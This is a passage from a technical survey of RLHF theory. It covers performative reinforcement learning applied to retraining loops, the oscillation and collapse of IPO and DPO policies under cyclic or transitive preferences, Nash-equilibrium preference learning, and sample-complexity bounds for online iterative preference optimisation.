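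Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner when an adversary has replaced part of its data. Their method limits the influence of extreme samples when estimating gradients. It converges to an approximately stable policy with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% halves the error. They mention chatbots as a target for such attacks, but their analysis covers only corruption of the states and rewards from which the policy learns. It doesn't cover corruption of the comparisons used to train the reward model, which is what a careless or malicious annotator in RLHF would cause.

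Other work looks for optimal policies instead of stable ones. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* includes a test with 5 states and 4 actions in which the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Under the uniform policy, every action has the same reward, ¼, so retraining leaves the policy unchanged. A policy that always chose the same action would receive a reward of 1 per step. The paper's method makes small random changes to the policy, measures how well each changed policy performs in the environment that policy produces, and moves in the direction that improved performance. In the test, it moved away from the uniform policy and reached a higher value.

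The paper proves that this method finds an optimal policy if the entropy penalty is strong enough compared with the environment's sensitivity. The paper's test doesn't meet that condition, because the uniform policy has zero gradient there without being optimal. The method can still leave the uniform policy, since every step moves 1% of the way towards an extreme policy however small the estimated gradient is. It would be impractical for RLHF, where every evaluation would need new comparisons and a refitted reward model. The test took 802,000 evaluations, from 401 steps with 1,000 pairs of trial policies each.

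Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the gradient directly as the usual policy gradient plus one term for the policy's effect on rewards and another for its effect on transitions. In their simulations, following this gradient earned a higher average return than the retraining methods of Mandal and colleagues and of Rank and colleagues. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it only places the value within $\epsilon + 1/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, and only $\epsilon$ can be made small. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy's value lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the remaining error can be half of that range.

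### RLHF as the case with fixed transitions

The simplest way to fit single-turn RLHF into the framework is to treat a whole response as one action.

| Performative reinforcement learning | Single-turn RLHF |
|---|---|
| State | prompt $x$ |
| Action | complete response $y$ |
| Starting distribution | the developer's set of prompts |
| Transitions | none, since the episode ends after the response |
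| Reward $r_\pi$ | score from the reward model refitted to comparisons of $\pi$'s responses |
| Occupancy measure | $P(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$ |
| Penalty | KL divergence from the reference policy |

One could also treat each token as an action and each unfinished text as a state. Transitions would still be fixed, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token beginnings for every prompt, so any bound that contains $|S|$ would be too loose to be useful.

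Fixed transitions mean that $\varepsilon_p=0$, and a single turn also means that $\gamma=0$. The theorem then requires $\lambda > 24|S|^{3/2}\varepsilon_r$. This still grows with the number of prompts, but only because the proof was built for changing transitions. When they are fixed, the set of possible occupancy measures is fixed too, and the dual problem is unnecessary. As noted above, each round's solution is the point of that set closest to $r_t/\lambda$. Moving to the closest point of a fixed convex set never increases the distance between two points, so

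$$\|d_{t+1}-d'_{t+1}\|\le\frac{\|r_t-r'_t\|}{\lambda}\le\frac{\varepsilon_r}{\lambda}\,\|d_t-d'_t\|$$

Retraining therefore converges whenever $\lambda>\varepsilon_r$, for any number of states and any discount factor. In the example with 10 states, this lowers the threshold for $\lambda$ from 2 million to 0.01.

RLHF uses a KL penalty instead of a quadratic one, but the same argument works. Suppose that moving the policy by a total variation distance of $t$ changes each refitted score by at most $\varepsilon_r t$, ignoring constants added to all scores for a prompt. The earlier bound for the exact KL-penalised optimum then implies that the next two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon_r t/(2\beta)$, so the loop converges if $\beta>\varepsilon_r/2$. For the linear reward model with penalty $m$ discussed earlier, $\varepsilon_r$ is at most $8/m$, so the loop converges if $\beta>4/m$. This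 is the same condition as before, although the policy is now the deployed model.

The size of $\varepsilon_r$ depends on how the developer refits the reward model. It is zero if the developer keeps the reward model fixed, or if the model is well-specified and the developer has unlimited comparisons of every response. It can be large if the model is misspecified. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, moving the policy from mostly long to almost always short changed the fitted weight on length from −0.85 to 1.00. This change makes $\varepsilon_r$ at least 1.8, so the guarantee can't apply when $\beta$ is below about 0.9. The loop in that example settled at $\beta=1$ and alternated at $\beta=0.1$.

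The finite-sample guarantees don't carry over to RLHF as easily. In the setting of Mandal and colleagues, the learner sees rewards only for actions the deployed policy took, and those actions must overlap with the ones that would be best in the new environment. In RLHF, the reward model can score any number of new responses during policy optimisation. The scarce data are the human comparisons used to refit the reward model. Performative reinforcement learning treats that refit as part of the environment and doesn't account for how many comparisons it requires.

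### Stability without a smooth reward

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the condition on $\varepsilon_r$. It considers a mixture of policies, from which the developer draws one at random for each deployment. The mixture is stable if no single policy would earn more reward on average in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. Mandal proves that an online learning method reaches such a mixture, up to an error that depends on how far the transitions can vary. The rewards may respond to the deployed policy in any way, even with sudden jumps. Some error can be unavoidable when the transitions also respond, but with fixed transitions the error disappears as the number of rounds grows.

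The method, Hedge, multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its estimated value times a step size. For single-turn RLHF with step size $1/\beta$, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward model refitted to comparisons of $\pi_t$'s responses. This is exactly what happens when a developer continues from the previous policy and measures the KL penalty from there. The theory of Brown and colleagues excludes that version of the loop because its policies may never settle. Mandal's result shows that a random draw from all its rounds can still be stable.

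The number of rounds is the difficulty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the standard analysis of Hedge bounds the average advantage of any fixed policy $\pi'$ after $T$ rounds by

$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{T}+\frac{1}{8\beta}$$

To bring this below 0.1 for a prompt with 10 equally likely responses, the developer can set $\beta=2.5$ and run about 115 rounds. For responses of 256 tokens with two equally likely choices at each token, the same $\beta$ requires about 8,900 rounds. These are worst-case numbers, but they give no useful guarantee to developers who run only a handful of rounds.

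### Stable and optimal policies in the loop

A stable policy in the RLHF loop maximises the KL-penalised score from the reward model that developers would fit to its own responses. Retraining can't improve that score, but people may still prefer other responses, because the reward $r_\pi$ in RLHF is only an estimate of what people want. In ordinary performative reinforcement learning, $r_\pi$ is the reward the learner actually receives after deployment.

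This difference causes a problem for methods that seek an optimal policy. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect stability, because its definition compares policies under the same reward model. Performative optimality, however, compares policies scored by different reward models, so which policy is optimal depends on the constants. If a developer shifts every refitted reward model so that its average score on the current policy's responses is zero, all policies earn the same score and the KL penalty makes the untrained reference policy optimal.

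It is more sensible to set the average score of the reference policy's responses to zero. The optimal policy then has the largest advantage over the reference, after the KL penalty, when each policy is scored by the reward model trained on its own outputs. With transitions fixed, the only extra term in Basu and colleagues' gradient comes from the policy's effect on its next reward model. Following that term can raise a policy's score without giving people better responses, because the score is only an estimate of what they want.

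## Oscillation and collapse when preferences are fed back directly

Some methods skip the separate reward model and update the policy directly from comparisons of its own responses, which makes the loop simple enough to solve. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) solve it for one such method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They find that the policy may never settle if people's preferences form a cycle, and that it may end up giving only one response if people agree on a ranking.

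### The IPO update

For a single prompt, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the developer samples both responses in each comparison. The win rate of response $i$ against those samples is $w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$. IPO looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i w_i - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

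This is the RLHF objective with the win rate in place of a learned score, so the solution has the same form as before, $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\,e^{w_i/\beta}$.

Developers can reach this solution by regression, using the loss $(g - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$ on each comparison, where $g$ is the amount by which training raises the log-odds of the winner over the loser. If there are only two responses and one wins with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest when $g = (p-\tfrac12)/\beta$ for that response. Even if people always choose the same response, $g$ stops at $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$, whereas fitting a Bradley-Terry model would push it towards infinity.

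To turn this into a loop, Chen and colleagues add two settings between 0 and 1. The first, $\alpha$, is how far the developer refreshes the reference policy, and the second, $\lambda$, is the share of samples that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. Each round then computes

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

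At $\alpha=1$, the developer measures the KL penalty from the previous policy, as in the compounding update described earlier. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum in every round.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a prompt has three responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The reference policy is uniform and stays fixed ($\alpha=0$), and all samples come from the current policy ($\lambda=1$). The uniform policy is a stable point, because each response then has a win rate of 50%. The table shows what happens when the loop starts slightly away from that point.

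| Round | A / B / C at β = 0.5 | A / B / C at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 30 / 30% | 40 / 30 / 30% |
| 1 | 33 / 31 / 36% | 32 / 21 / 47% |
| 2 | 32 / 34 / 34% | 9 / 50 / 41% |
| 3 | 33 / 34 / 33% | 28 / 68 / 4% |
| 4 | 34 / 33 / 33% | 96 / 3 / 2% |
| 5 | 33 / 33 / 33% | 2 / 0 / 97% |
| 6 | 33 / 33 / 33% | 0 / 98 / 2% |

A linear approximation explains the difference. If the policy deviates from uniform by $d$, win rates change by $\tilde A d$, where $\tilde A$ is the preference matrix minus ½ in every entry. For this cycle, $\tilde A$ rotates $d$ by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by $0.4\sqrt3 \approx 0.69$. Near the uniform policy, the update multiplies changes in win rates by $1/(3\beta)$. Each round therefore multiplies the length of the deviation by about $0.23/\beta$, so the loop settles near the uniform policy if β is above about 0.23 and moves away from it if β is lower.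 The toy loop with a fitted line overshot in a similar way, but here the policy responds to people's actual preferences.

After enough rounds at β = 0.1, each new policy beats its predecessor in 87% of comparisons, but wins exactly 50% of the time against the original uniform policy. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the previous policy would mistakenly see a large improvement every round.

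With the other settings included, the multiplier becomes

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (0.23\,\lambda/\beta)^2}$$

Drawing half the samples from the uniform policy halves the lowest safe β to 0.12. Setting α to 0.9 raises it to 0.53. At α = 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every β, but deviations can grow slowly. At β = 2, a deviation takes about 100 rounds to double, far more than developers usually run.

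Cycles can arise even if no individual has cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of people who each have one strong preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to 1, the second 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2. If the groups are the same size, the preferred response in each pair wins two-thirds of comparisons across the population.

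### When the loop must settle

Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges from any starting policy, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|\tilde A\| < 1$$

where $\|\tilde A\|$ is the most by which $\tilde A$ can stretch a vector. In the rock-paper-scissors case with α = 0 and λ = 1, this requires β above 0.35. Between 0.23 and 0.35, the linear approximation shows convergence only from nearby policies.

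For $K$ responses, their general bound on $\|\tilde A\|$ is $(K-1)/2$, so the condition could require a β of about 250 for 1,000 responses. With a fixed reference, the total variation argument from the previous section gives a condition that does not depend on $K$. Moving the policy by a distance $t$ changes any win rate by at most $\lambda t$, so the next policies differ by at most $\lambda t/(2\beta)$, and the loop converges whenever $\beta > \lambda/2$. This argument works because win rates always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a refitted reward model's scores may change by much more.

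### What a reward model does with a cycle

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, so its log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of its log-odds for A over B and for B over C. If it predicts that A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, it must also predict that A beats C 98.8% of the time, even if people choose A over C only 10% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this built-in transitivity a "decisive disadvantage" of such models.

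Fitting one anyway makes it match each response's average win rate on the sampled data:

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

On data from the uniform policy, A, B and C each have an average win rate of 50%, so their fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C's fitted score is 1.36 above A's, and B's is 1.36 below A's. The model then predicts that C beats B 94% of the time, although people prefer B 90% of the time. This error barely affects the fit because only 2% of the sampled pairs compare B with C. Training on these scores moves the policy towards C, and the next refit favours B.

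Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also trains the policy without a separate reward model, but it uses the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a separate score for every response and then solving the KL-penalised problem exactly. Chen and colleagues' results for DPO therefore also describe an idealised RLHF loop with a fully flexible reward model. Chen and colleagues show that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

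In the rock-paper-scissors case, the DPO multiplier is $0.92/\beta$, four times IPO's, because near a 50% win rate, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a 0.04 difference in score. At β = 0.5, IPO settles but DPO moves away from the uniform policy. DPO's general convergence guarantee is also much weaker. With four responses, a fixed reference, half the samples from a uniform source and scores spanning a range of 2, it requires a β of about 300.

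### Collapse when people agree

The policy can collapse even when preferences contain no cycle. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if people's choices follow a ranking and the preference between two responses is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and any response ranked in between. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property. They prove that under strongly transitive preferences with α = 1, the probability of the top response tends to 1 and the policy's entropy tends to zero, even if the original reference policy and the fixed source cover every response.

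With α below 1, the policy keeps some variety. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ in the update shows how much:

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}} + \frac{w_i-w_j}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

Refreshing the reference has the same long-run effect as keeping it fixed and lowering the KL coefficient to $\beta(1-\alpha)$. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the better one wins 90% of comparisons, and the reference is uniform. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy in the long run gives the better response 69% of the time with $\alpha = 0$ and 99.97% with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, that rate reaches 98% after five rounds and keeps rising.

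With α = 1, even a trivial preference leads to collapse. If one response wins 51% of comparisons, 50 rounds at β = 0.1 raise its share of the policy's outputs from 50% to over 99%. Developers usually want the policy to concentrate on a clearly better response, but here people would hardly notice the improvement, and almost all of the next round's pairs would contain the same response twice.

Chen and colleagues argue that more on-policy sampling also pushes the loop towards collapse, but the evidence is mixed. Their lower bound on concentration grows with λ but also contains a factor of $1-\lambda$, so it becomes uninformative when all samples come from the policy. In their simulations, raising λ increased the final entropy slightly on average. In the two-response example, λ has no effect, because $w_i-w_j$ is 0.4 whichever response the developer samples more often.

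On-policy sampling can also improve the result. Suppose A beats each of B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. With uniform sampling and β = 0.05, IPO trains a policy that outputs B 95% of the time, because B beats C so often. With on-policy sampling, C almost disappears, and the loop settles on a policy that outputs A 54% of the time and B 46% of the time. This is an improvement because the most likely response is now A, which beats both of the others.

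Experiments with language models also suggest that the best source of comparisons varies. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO, using a small preference model in place of human judges. In the first round, on-policy data raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a standard benchmark by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a fixed data set. Zephyr-7B gained more from the fixed data set (12.7 points against 5.6). But after training on the fixed data, Zephyr gained more from on-policy data in the second round (12.5 points against 3.0). Sun and colleagues suggest that models first need diverse responses and later benefit more from high-quality ones. The analysis of IPO can't capture this, because it assumes unlimited data.

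### Simulations with rated responses

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a data set of 35,331 responses that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They chose four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. They kept the 4,924 cases that were strongly transitive and the 118 that were cyclic.

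The update formula ran for 3,000 rounds in each case. For IPO, the average size of the oscillations in the cyclic cases grew with α and with λ/β, although it varied a lot between cases. In the strongly transitive cases, raising α or lowering β brought entropy close to zero. For DPO, α made little difference to the oscillations, while β and λ mattered more.

Only 1.6% of the prompts produced cycles, and choosing the qualities at random made cycles possible even where people would have chosen consistently, so these results don't show how common cycles are in real comparisons.

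Chen and colleagues also repeated some simulations with preferences estimated from only five comparisons per pair. Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occurred, but individual runs could differ greatly. Because every pair had the same number of comparisons and the estimates stayed fixed throughout each run, these simulations leave out the shortage of data on rare responses described earlier.

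### Looking for an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. They look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is the uniform policy.

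The equilibrium can also be less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose the first of the three groups in the example makes up 32.3% of people and the other two 33.8% each. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to uniformly sampled comparisons always gives response 1. If the first group is slightly larger than the others, the policy switches entirely to response 2. In the equilibrium for the original group sizes, responses 1 and 2 each appear 33.8% of the time and response 3 appears 32.3% of the time. These frequencies change smoothly with the groups' sizes.

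With a KL penalty, the game becomes the one that *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies to diffusion models, which generate images:

$$J(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

One player maximises $J$ and the other minimises it. At equilibrium, both play the policy $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ contains the win rates against $\pi$ itself. This policy is also the stable point of the IPO loop with a fixed reference and on-policy sampling, but Nash methods change how training reaches it.

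Smaller steps can be enough to stop the cycling. In rock-paper-scissors at β = 0.1, the plain loop cycles because its multiplier is 2.3. If the developer raises β to 1 and sets α to 0.9, the equilibrium stays the same because $\beta(1-\alpha)$ is still 0.1. The multiplier, however, falls to 0.93, so the loop settles. Refreshing the reference is therefore harmful at a fixed β but can help if the developer raises β to compensate.

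Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, also takes limited steps. It compares the current policy's responses with those of a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies. They prove that the final policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which a neural network can't do exactly.

Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all policies from the run. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that using this average would require storing and running every past language model. Extragradient methods instead take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, and use those win rates to update the original policy. In rock-paper-scissors with α = 1 and β = 0.5, an ordinary update increases the deviation by 10% per round, while an extragradient update reduces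 it by 9%. The extragradient update requires a second set of comparisons or preference-model predictions each round.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stabilises self-play differently, with a proximal point method. Each step looks for a policy that is the best response to itself, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. In the same example, an exact step also shrinks the deviation by 9%. Finding the policy for each step takes several self-play updates. The paper proves that the final policy converges with high probability, under a more realistic description of how training changes the policy than earlier work used.

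These guarantees address cycling more than collapse. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always gives that response, and only the penalty preserves any variety.

The guarantees are also about the preference model's judgements, which may differ from people's. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially doesn't depend on which policy produced its training data. Like the earlier result for reward models, this holds only if the model is well specified and the data cover every relevant pair.

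## Sample-complexity guarantees for online iterative RLHF

Convergence theorems describe where retraining ends up, but they don't say how good the final policy is by people's standards. Sample-complexity theorems do, and they also count the comparisons. As before, $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true reward minus its KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest $J$. A typical theorem says that after $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the developer has a policy $\hat\pi$ with

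$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \Delta$$

The theorem gives the $n$ that is enough for any chosen shortfall $\Delta$.

A loop can meet this guarantee without being stable. Many of these theorems cover only the best policy from a run, which the developer has to find with a validation set, and the policies may still be changing when the run ends. Stability doesn't imply the guarantee either, since earlier examples showed that a stable reward model can train a bad policy.

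### Linear rewards and an exploring policy

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models RLHF as a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and gets feedback. The KL penalty uses a fixed reference policy. The true reward is $\theta^*\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ contains $d$ known features and has length at most 1, and the unknown weights $\theta^*$ have length at most $B$. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

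Each round of their algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
2. Compute the main policy $\hat\pi$, the exact KL-penalised optimum for $\hat\theta$.
3. Choose an exploring policy that differs from the main policy in ways the data say little about.
4. For each prompt in a new batch, sample one response from each policy and ask people to compare them.

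The learner needs a measure of uncertainty for the third step. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two compared responses, and let $\Sigma$ be the sum over past rounds of the average $zz^\top$, plus $\lambda I$ for a small $\lambda$. The uncertainty about a feature difference $v$ is then $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. With a single feature that always differs by 1, this equals $1/\sqrt{\lambda+t}$ after $t$ rounds.

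The algorithm finds a policy with a shortfall of order $\Delta$ within about $d\log d$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of comparisons is

$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\Delta^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^B+e^{-B}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward gap of $B$, and it shrinks exponentially as $B$ grows.

With 10 features, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 260,000 comparisons. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for the last layer of a reward model, it gives 43 billion. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues cite 1.4 million newly collected comparisons for Llama 2. The formula describes the worst case, so a real reward model may need far fewer comparisons, but the theorem can't establish this.

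### Why the exploring policy works

The proof starts from an exact expression for the shortfall. Let $h(\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's responses. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = (\theta^*-\hat\theta)\cdot\big(h(\pi^*)-h(\hat\pi)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the first term on the right by $\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma$ times the uncertainty about $h(\pi^*)-h(\hat\pi)$. The factor $\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma$ measures the error on comparisons the learner has already seen, and maximum likelihood keeps it small. The uncertainty is harder to control, because the learner doesn't know $\pi^*$.

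Since the shortfall is never negative, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$ can't exceed the bound on the first term. The learner can therefore form a confidence set of all policies whose KL divergence from $\hat\pi$ is small enough relative to their uncertainty, and this set contains $\pi^*$ with high probability. The exploring policy is the one in the set with the highest uncertainty, so its uncertainty is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$.

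Comparing responses from the exploring and main policies then reduces the relevant uncertainty, because each such round enlarges $\Sigma$ in the direction where it was smallest. The elliptical potential lemma shows that in $d$ dimensions, a learner can encounter a highly uncertain direction only about $d$ times, up to logarithms. So within about $d\log d$ rounds, there must be one where uncertainty is low even for the exploring policy, and the main policy's shortfall in that round is small.

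For neural networks, this uncertainty has no simple formula, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues mention pairing responses from two training checkpoints, changing the sampling temperature, and taking the best of several samples. These methods make the two responses differ, but not necessarily in a direction where the reward estimate is uncertain. If the initial data are diverse, the theory allows the second response to come from the reference policy, which is simpler.

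### Coverability in place of coverage

Sampling from the latest policy also explores a little, because the policy is random. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show how slow this can be for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and retrains on all comparisons so far. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a prompt with two responses and a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink with $\beta$, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a shortfall of at least 1/8. With one comparison per round, this is about 134,000 comparisons at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$.

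This resembles the earlier example of a good response that the policy never produced, but it can happen without extrapolation error, because the better response is too rare under the reference policy to be found.

Their method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference. XPO also adds a bonus to the loss, with weight $\kappa$:

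$$\kappa\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Since training minimises the loss, the bonus moves probability away from responses that the reference already gives. The closed form of the KL-penalised optimum explains why this counts as optimism. It implies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - \beta\log Z$$

where $r$ is the reward for which $\pi$ is optimal and $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value of $J$ under that reward. Suppose we shift $r$ so that it averages zero on the reference's responses. A policy that gives those responses lower probability then corresponds to a reward with a higher $\beta\log Z$. In other words, it assumes that better responses exist elsewhere. If the assumption is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the next comparisons expose the error.

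After $T$ comparisons, the best policy from the run satisfies, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $V$ is the largest size of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for any candidate. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is, for a single prompt,

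$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu\,\max_{\pi,\,y}\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Coverage requires the reference policy's responses to include those of every candidate policy. Coverability requires this only of some distribution $\mu$, which the learner doesn't need to know. For two responses, the uniform distribution gives a coefficient of at most 2, however rare the better response is under the reference policy. XPO therefore avoids the exponential delay in the two-response example.

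The condition is more demanding for long texts. If every possible response is almost certain under some candidate policy, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about as large as the number of responses, so the bound is useful only when the candidates overlap much more. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss, but this loss is generally not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ falls. In their preliminary experiment, XPO needed fewer comparisons to match DPO variants that lacked its bonus.

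### General preferences

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's choices come from a reward. Its learner fits a preference model instead of a reward model. The target is the Nash policy of the KL-penalised game described earlier. A policy's shortfall is how much worse it does than the Nash policy when each faces its toughest opponent. When the KL terms are negligible, a shortfall of $\Delta$ means people prefer the policy's responses at least $50\%-\Delta$ of the time against any other policy.

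The algorithm again pairs a main policy with an exploring one. In place of the number of features, the bound uses the eluder coefficient $E$, which limits how often new comparisons can surprise a learner whose model fits the old ones. With $N$ candidate preference models and $T$ rounds, where $T$ is about $2E$, the total number of comparisons is

$$\frac{18\,T^2\log(2TN/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For $E = 10$, $N = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 9.8 million. The formula contains no exponential of the reward range, because win probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but $E$ can contain one. In an example with Bradley-Terry preferences and linear rewards, Ye and colleagues bound the uncertainty by $1+e^B$ times its value in the linear analysis.

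They also give a reason not to rely on a fixed data set. The average KL divergence between responses from two published chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, was 456, so data from one would cover the other's responses very poorly.

In the experiments, three rounds of online training produced a policy that beat one trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the preference model that had labelled the training data. On a different set of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the online policy won 17.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4's own responses, and the offline policy won 9.4%. The online method used the best of four samples as its exploring policy and also refitted its own preference model each round, so the experiments don't show how much exploration contributed.

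### Faster rates from the KL penalty

The bounds so far grow like $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can reduce this to $1/\Delta$. By the exact regret formula given earlier, the shortfall with a KL penalty is proportional to the variance of the reward model's error, divided by $\beta$. The variance falls like $1/n$, so the shortfall does too. Older proofs bounded the shortfall by the average size of the error, which falls only like $1/\sqrt n$.

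Their algorithm needs just two batches. The developer collects $n_1$ comparisons of the reference policy's responses, fits a reward model and trains an intermediate policy. They then collect $n_2$ comparisons of that policy's responses, refit on both batches and train the final policy. For $N$ candidate reward functions with values up to $B$, it is enough to have, up to constants,

$$n_1 \approx \frac{D^2 e^B\log (N/\delta)}{\beta^2}, \qquad n_2 \approx \frac{e^B\log (N/\delta)}{\beta\Delta}$$

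The coverage coefficient $D^2$ is the largest squared error on any response, divided by the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. If the model scores each response separately and the reference policy produces one of them with probability $p$, then $D^2$ grows like $1/p$.

The first batch only has to bring every score's error below about $\beta$. At that accuracy, the final policy is at most $e^4\approx 55$ times as likely as the intermediate policy to give any response, so the second batch covers the final policy's responses well. Coverage therefore adds to the number of samples needed but doesn't multiply the $1/\Delta$ term.

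Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for small $\Delta$, no algorithm can need fewer comparisons in the worst case than the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\Delta},\ \frac{\log N}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

The faster rate applies only when the shortfall $\Delta$ is below $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, $1/(\beta\Delta)$ is 10,000 while $1/\Delta^2$ is a million. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, so the KL penalty does not improve the rate until $\Delta$ is below 0.0001.

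The saving also disappears if the developer cares only about reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can lower reward by up to $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$, where $y^*$ is the best response. To guarantee a reward within $\Delta$ of that of $y^*$, the developer must lower $\beta$ in proportion to $\Delta$, which brings back the $1/\Delta^2$ rate.

### When greedy sampling is enough

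The algorithms of Xiong, Xie and Ye and their colleagues all explore deliberately. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can do without. In each round, the learner fits a reward model to all past comparisons and takes the exact KL-penalised optimum. It then compares one response from this policy with one from the fixed reference. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $E$ now be the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is similar to the coefficient above. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most of order

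$$e^{1/\beta}\,E\,\log(NT/\delta)$$

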